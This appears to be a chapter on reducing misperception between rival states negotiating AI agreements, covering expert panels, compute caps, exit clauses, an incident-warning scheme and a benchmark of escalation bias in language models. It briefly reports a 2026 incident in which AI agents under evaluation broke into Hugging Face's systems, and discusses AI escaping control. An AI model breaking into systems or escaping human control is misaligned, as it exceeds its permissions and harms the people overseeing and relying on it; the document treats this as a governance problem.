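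Assigned dissent means ordering someone to argue against the prevailing view, to catch shared errors that discussion alone does not remove. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth found that people who sincerely disagree stimulate better thinking than people told to play devil's advocate. Israeli military intelligence set up a unit of professional dissenters after the surprise attack of 1973, and still had one when Hamas surprised Israel in October 2023. That failure does not prove the unit useless, since nobody can count the mistakes it prevented.

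The choice of dissenters also matters. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outsiders, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of the Soviet Union. The organisers chose people who already thought the agency was too complacent. The panel found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a way to detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway. A second panel, told to argue that the CIA was too alarmed, would have made the exercise fairer.

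Governments can also ask outsiders for forecasts. The tournament's best volunteers had only public information, but they outperformed the other participants year after year. An outside forecast is most useful when it could change a decision. In the assurance game, restraint makes sense if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to reciprocate. An official who puts that chance at 50 per cent would race. If outsiders put it at 86 per cent and he gives both estimates equal weight, his estimate rises to 68 per cent and he chooses restraint. But outsiders cannot see secret intelligence, and nobody can score a forecast about a weapon that stays hidden.

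### Drafts that neither rival owns

A mediator can reduce reactive devaluation by writing the proposals. In the single-text method, the mediator asks each side to criticise a draft, revises it, and repeats this until the mediator can't improve it further. Neither side has to accept or reject the draft until then. At Camp David in September 1978, President Carter's team went through about 23 drafts in 13 days with Egypt and Israel, which signed a peace treaty the following March.

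It is hard to know how much the method contributed, because Egypt badly wanted the Sinai peninsula back and the United States offered Egypt and Israel a great deal of aid. The 1986 street survey is more direct evidence. People found the disarmament plan much more acceptable when it was attributed to a neutral source than to Gorbachev, though the survey only covered pedestrians.

A mediator's draft loses this advantage if one side suspects that the other supplied the wording. The United States and China would also struggle to find a mediator with as much influence over them as Carter had over Egypt and Israel. And when a text needs everyone's consent, repeated revision can weaken its wording until nobody objects. In the autonomous weapons talks, for example, "functionally integrated" became the looser "operating together".

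Joint drafting is easier to arrange. The superpowers wrote their strategic arms treaties as joint texts, with brackets around the disputed words, which exposed disagreements before anyone signed. A joint group comparing the two language versions line by line would probably have noticed in 1971 that "together with" and "pri" meant different things. Brackets do little about reactive devaluation, however, because each side can still see who wanted which wording.

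### Experts who talk before the diplomats

In 1976 governments set up a successor to the 1958 Conference of Experts. Its seismologists spent twenty years designing a seismic monitoring network and ran three large international trials of it. Their work became the basis for the monitoring system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That system has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. A similar group for AI could have American and Chinese engineers try to hide a training run from each other in a data centre built for the purpose.

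Technical work can also lead governments to change positions they took without checking the figures. During the law of the sea negotiations of the 1970s, India proposed that companies pay $60 million in advance for each deep-seabed mining site, while the United States wanted no advance fee. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built a cost model, which indicated that India's fee would make mining almost impossible but that companies could afford a smaller one. Both delegations changed their positions.

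Neither success was enough to secure full participation. The United States never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, partly because President Reagan objected to its rules on seabed mining. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

Unofficial talks let experts explore ideas that their governments are not ready to propose. The Pugwash conferences did this for missile defence. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismologists and their instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site. This was a small sign that Moscow might accept foreign monitoring. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and called for a rule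 that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval.

A government can mistake an expert's private opinion for an official offer, as may have happened with Wiesner's remarks about inspections in 1962. Experts can reduce this risk by stating in writing that they speak only for themselves, and by sending both governments the same record of what they said.

### The UN's scientific panel

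The United Nations General Assembly created a standing panel of 40 experts on AI in August 2025. States approved its members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). The panel reviews existing research and makes no policy recommendations. It covers only non-military AI, so it cannot help much with autonomous weapons.

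Governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports, which take six or seven years, but they do not approve the UN AI panel's findings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) reports that during the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have more influence over the AI panel and richer countries refused. Independence lets the AI panel report every year. But it also gives up an advantage, because a government finds it harder to disown a summary it has approved line by line.

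In a preliminary report published on 1 July 2026, the panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). On 21 September the panel released a brief on an incident that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It concluded that stopping those agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones (United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026)).

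States have mainly used the panel's work as material for discussion. The preliminary report came out days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and a speaker at the opening session cited the panel's work when calling for more investment. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that the co-chairs afterwards reported that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. There is little public evidence so far that any government has relied on the panel's findings when negotiating an agreement.

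One reason may be that governments want something else from the process. IT-Online reported that in written submissions before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The panel's membership could also weaken its authority. The Council on Foreign Relations counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, and Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee's links with state institutions. The next Dialogue is in May 2027.

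### Small steps and adjustable limits

Negotiators can also reduce the trust an agreement requires by dividing it into steps. Suppose a deal is worth 20 points to a government if both sides keep it, but the government would lose 100 if it disarmed at once and its rival cheated. If the rival is 60 per cent likely to be honest, the deal is worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 100, or −28. If the deal is instead divided into ten equal steps and a dishonest rival cheats on the first, the government loses only 10 and stops. The deal is then worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10, or +8.

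A patient cheater would carry out the first nine steps, from which the government gains 18 points, and cheat on the last, when the government has little left to defend itself with. The loss could again be 100, and the deal would then be worth about −21. Small steps therefore help most if each side can recover from a late betrayal, for instance because chips were stored under joint seal instead of destroyed.

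Agreements on AI also need limits that can change with the technology. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets its members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote, without a new round of ratification. Members have done this several times, with the help of regular scientific assessments. The United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them in this way, and in an agreement between only the two of them, either could block a change.

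They could instead agree that the limit on training compute will tighten automatically unless both vote to stop it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by 80 per cent a year, as assumed earlier, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 4.5 × 10²⁵ after six months. This forecast could be wrong. If the compute needed only halves each year, then after two years the limit would be about six times stricter than the parties intended, and their companies would be pressing them to leave the agreement.

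### The commission of 1972

The usual model for settling disputes about compliance is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union created under the ABM Treaty. Each government appointed a commissioner and a small staff, who met in Geneva at least twice a year. Either side could ask about anything that looked suspicious, and the other could volunteer information to explain it. The commission also worked out procedures for dismantling weapons. It had no judge and took no votes, and it kept its proceedings secret unless both sides agreed to publish them.

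Its first decade went fairly well. In 1973 the Americans asked about new Soviet silos of an unusual design, which would have broken the 1972 freeze if they had been for missiles. The Soviets said they were launch-control posts, and the Americans accepted this after watching the construction. The Soviets complained about large shelters over American missile silos, which blocked the view of their satellites. The Americans said the shelters protected the construction work from the weather, but in 1977 they reduced the shelters' size by about half. In 1976 the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling old launchers, admitted it, and agreed to a new timetable.

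The commission did much worse with a deliberate violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989, after Soviet policy had changed.

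Secrecy helped each side correct a problem without public embarrassment, but it also prevented Americans who distrusted the process from seeing what it had achieved. An AI commission might publish the number of questions asked and settled while keeping the details private. It would also need engineers from the companies, because diplomats could not explain an odd pattern in a data centre's electricity use.

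### Conditions for leaving

A government may refuse a good agreement because it fears it could never get out. Finke studied how governments might end a cap on training compute, and found that none of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties he surveyed set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had succeeded. They mostly dealt with how a single member could leave. An AI agreement could use several conditions for raising or ending its cap.

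| When the cap would rise or end | Advantage | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| After a fixed time | Everyone knows the date | Developers prepare to race as soon as it arrives |
| When experts judge AI safe enough | Addresses the actual danger | Governments may disagree with the experts |
| After a period without serious AI incidents | Easy to count | Someone can stage an incident, and a quiet period under the cap may not show that larger models are safe |
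| When a joint international AI project exists | Reduces competition | One essential member can refuse to join and keep the cap in place |

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the safety conditions for relaxing the cap. These would include preparation for AI systems that escape control and for catastrophic misuse. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

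The proposed four-month notice period for leaving the agreement matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so a member that saw an outsider starting to build could leave in time to stay ahead. Finke notes that the period would have to change if construction got faster. Nearly three quarters of the 86 earlier treaties in one study had longer notice periods.

Five years, however, may be too long for a fixed cap. Five years at the same 80 per cent rate would let a developer under the cap build a model that would originally have needed 3,125 times as much compute. The cap might no longer restrict much while the organisation was still discussing when to relax it.

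Exit clauses also need precise wording. In 1993 North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before the notice ended. In 2003 it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice, and many governments still do not accept that it has left. An AI agreement could require a member that suspends its withdrawal to give full notice again if it later decides to leave. It could also require any departing member to meet the others during the notice period, which would give the others a chance to find out whether it was reacting to a country outside the agreement or preparing to race against them.

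### An incident-warning agreement

Suppose two states that distrust each other want to avoid mistaking AI accidents for attacks. Like the United States and China, they already have a channel for warnings but have not publicly defined what should be reported through it. They could borrow an idea from the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks. Under those rules, a government must answer four questions about an outbreak, such as whether it is unusual and whether it could spread abroad. If the answer to any two is yes, the government has to report the outbreak within 24 hours of making the assessment.

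| Part of the agreement | Possible terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any two of these: an AI system acted without permission; it entered computers in the other country; it disrupted power, hospitals, banks or armed forces; its operator cannot confirm that it has stopped |
| Deadline | The company tells its government within six hours of suspecting this, and the government warns the other state within another six |
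| Recipient | A technical centre with staff on duty day and night |
| Evidence | Times, network addresses, the systems affected and whether the AI is still running, with activity logs to follow within three days |
| Follow-up | Standard questions, with answers due within two days, and then a standing commission if the states still disagree |

**The trigger.** An AI system that entered a foreign government's private database would meet the first two conditions, even if it did no damage. A system that escaped its operator's control in its own country would meet the first and the last. States would find the second case harder to report, because they would reveal a failure the other side might never have noticed. The UN panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. Neither rival wrote this definition, which is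 an advantage, but an official on a night shift needs questions that can be answered more quickly.

The first six hours of the deadline start when the company becomes suspicious, so it cannot delay a warning by investigating first. The company can therefore state in the warning that the cause is unknown. Each state would need a law obliging its companies to report, and the agreement should require one.

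A minister may be asleep or under orders not to answer a call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In 1988, Washington and Moscow opened permanent centres for exchanging arms-control messages, and routine messages kept the connection working even when relations were bad. Similar centres for AI could exchange a test message every day.

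The earlier break-in example assumed that a government would never send a warning about an attack it had ordered. A clever attacker might send one to make the attack look like an accident. Suppose a government would do this for 30 per cent of its attacks and would report 90 per cent of real accidents. A warning should then reduce the estimated chance of an attack from the initial 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent. If the demand for logs made false warnings so difficult that an attacker would send one only 5 per cent of the time, a warning should reduce the estimate to about 2 per cent.

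**Follow-up questions.** The receiving state could ask whether other copies of the system are running, which of its own computers it should disconnect, whether any government agency was using the system, and what the operator has done to stop it. "We do not know yet" should be an acceptable answer at first. The sending state should not have to hand over the model, because that requirement would give it a strong reason to stay silent.

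Punishing a state for an honest warning would have the same effect. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries responded by banning travel from southern Africa. The two states could promise not to sanction each other for a warning alone, while keeping the right to respond to an incident that the other concealed. The agreement would still do little about deliberate hacking, which both states probably intend to continue.

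### Rehearsing a crisis

Officials could find many of the faults in such an agreement by rehearsing it. The European Leadership Network, a group of current and former European leaders, has been developing a simulation of nuclear decision-making. The simulation draws on *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)* (2024), in which the network lists risks that new technologies bring to nuclear command, such as cyberattacks and overreliance on machines.

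*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop that used the simulation. Each group went through the same crisis three times. The first round used ordinary intelligence and diplomacy, and the second added deepfakes, cyberattacks and false information made with AI. In the third, the software also warned participants when a bias might affect their judgement, without recommending a decision.

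Participants thought that leaders would trust an AI system when it agreed with them and ignore it when it did not. One said of the system's output, "It confirmed what we were already thinking". Participants also noticed how easily they treated conciliatory gestures as tricks. These observations are useful, but Pogrebna and Paul report no measured effect of the warnings. Every group received the warnings last, after playing the same crisis twice, so any improvement could have come from practice. A better test would give the warnings to a random half of the groups in their first round.

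People can also learn the wrong history from a simulation. Pogrebna and Paul cite Able Archer 83 as an example of how close nuclear states have come to catastrophe, but Miles found little sign that the exercise frightened Soviet leaders. Researchers could test the incident agreement by giving half the groups a precise trigger and the other half only the word "incident", then comparing how often the groups in each half mistook an accident for an attack.

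### AI advisers for diplomats

Diplomats can already ask AI models for summaries, options and advice. Models are cheap to consult and have no career interests, but they can have biases of their own. In March 2025, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI published a test of seven models, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 400 scenarios written by specialists and varied the countries in them to produce 66,473 questions. Each question asked what a country should do and offered two or three answers.

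Of the seven models tested, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The other two were Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. The more escalatory group included a Chinese model and American ones, so the developer's nationality does not explain the difference. All seven models are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would answer.

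The models also gave different countries different advice. Jensen and colleagues found that the models often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* makes the stronger claim that every model was more likely to recommend escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. It also reports a strong preference for cooperation, especially for the United States and Britain. Perhaps the models associated those two countries with a more active role in the world, whether through cooperation or force.

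An American negotiator who used such a model to plan her own moves and predict China's might get bold advice and expect too much caution from China. But the benchmark has no correct answers to compare the advice with. Countries differ in their allies and military strength, so advice that suits one may not suit another.

Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 research records, mostly by title and abstract, and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI for foreign policy. Seven of them used strategy games such as Diplomacy. Researchers seldom tested whether an AI system helped produce lasting terms, or how well it handled the order of concessions and the gradual building of trust. Governments may have run such tests in secret.

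Pozniak and Sania want researchers to test specific tasks, such as finding ambiguous clauses in a draft or tracking compliance, and to compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together. These tests could also measure reactive devaluation in a model, because a researcher can show it the same draft treaty repeatedly and change only the name of the government that announced it. This would not work with a foreign minister. A model that did well on the tests might still not help if officials listened to it only when they agreed with it. If several ministries or allies used the same model, they could all make the same mistake.

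### When interests conflict

One objection to all these proposals is that they do not help governments that want incompatible things. The American delegate opposed the UN panel on grounds of sovereignty, and objected to UN attempts to regulate technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition". She did not complain that anyone had misunderstood her government, and more scientific reports will not remove her objections. Better understanding can even prevent an agreement, if Grynaviski is right that some agreements depend on each side misunderstanding the other.

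The objection is strong against measures that only correct beliefs, such as calibration training, neutral drafts and expert panels. In the version of the game where exploiting a restrained rival yields 5, even a perfectly informed government would exploit that rival. The objection is weaker against measures that change what a government gains by cheating.

Suppose the two states play that game every year, and each gives every year 60 per cent of the weight of the year before. Permanent joint restraint, at 4 points a year, is worth a weighted total of 10 to each state. A state that cheats gets 5 a year until its rival finds out, and 2 a year once both are racing. Cheating is worth 8 if the rival finds out after one year, 9.8 after two and about 10.9 after three, so restraint is better only if the rival finds out within two years. Faster inspections and a working commission could therefore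 sustain an agreement even between governments that understand each other perfectly and have conflicting interests.

The calculation assumes that the betrayed side can start racing again and reduce the cheater's gains. If one undetected year of AI development gave a state a permanent advantage, the threat of later retaliation would not deter it. The agreement would then have to expose cheating within months, or let other members stop it directly, for example by holding keys to one another's data centres. Governments would have to accept those arrangements before they knew whether they could trust each other.
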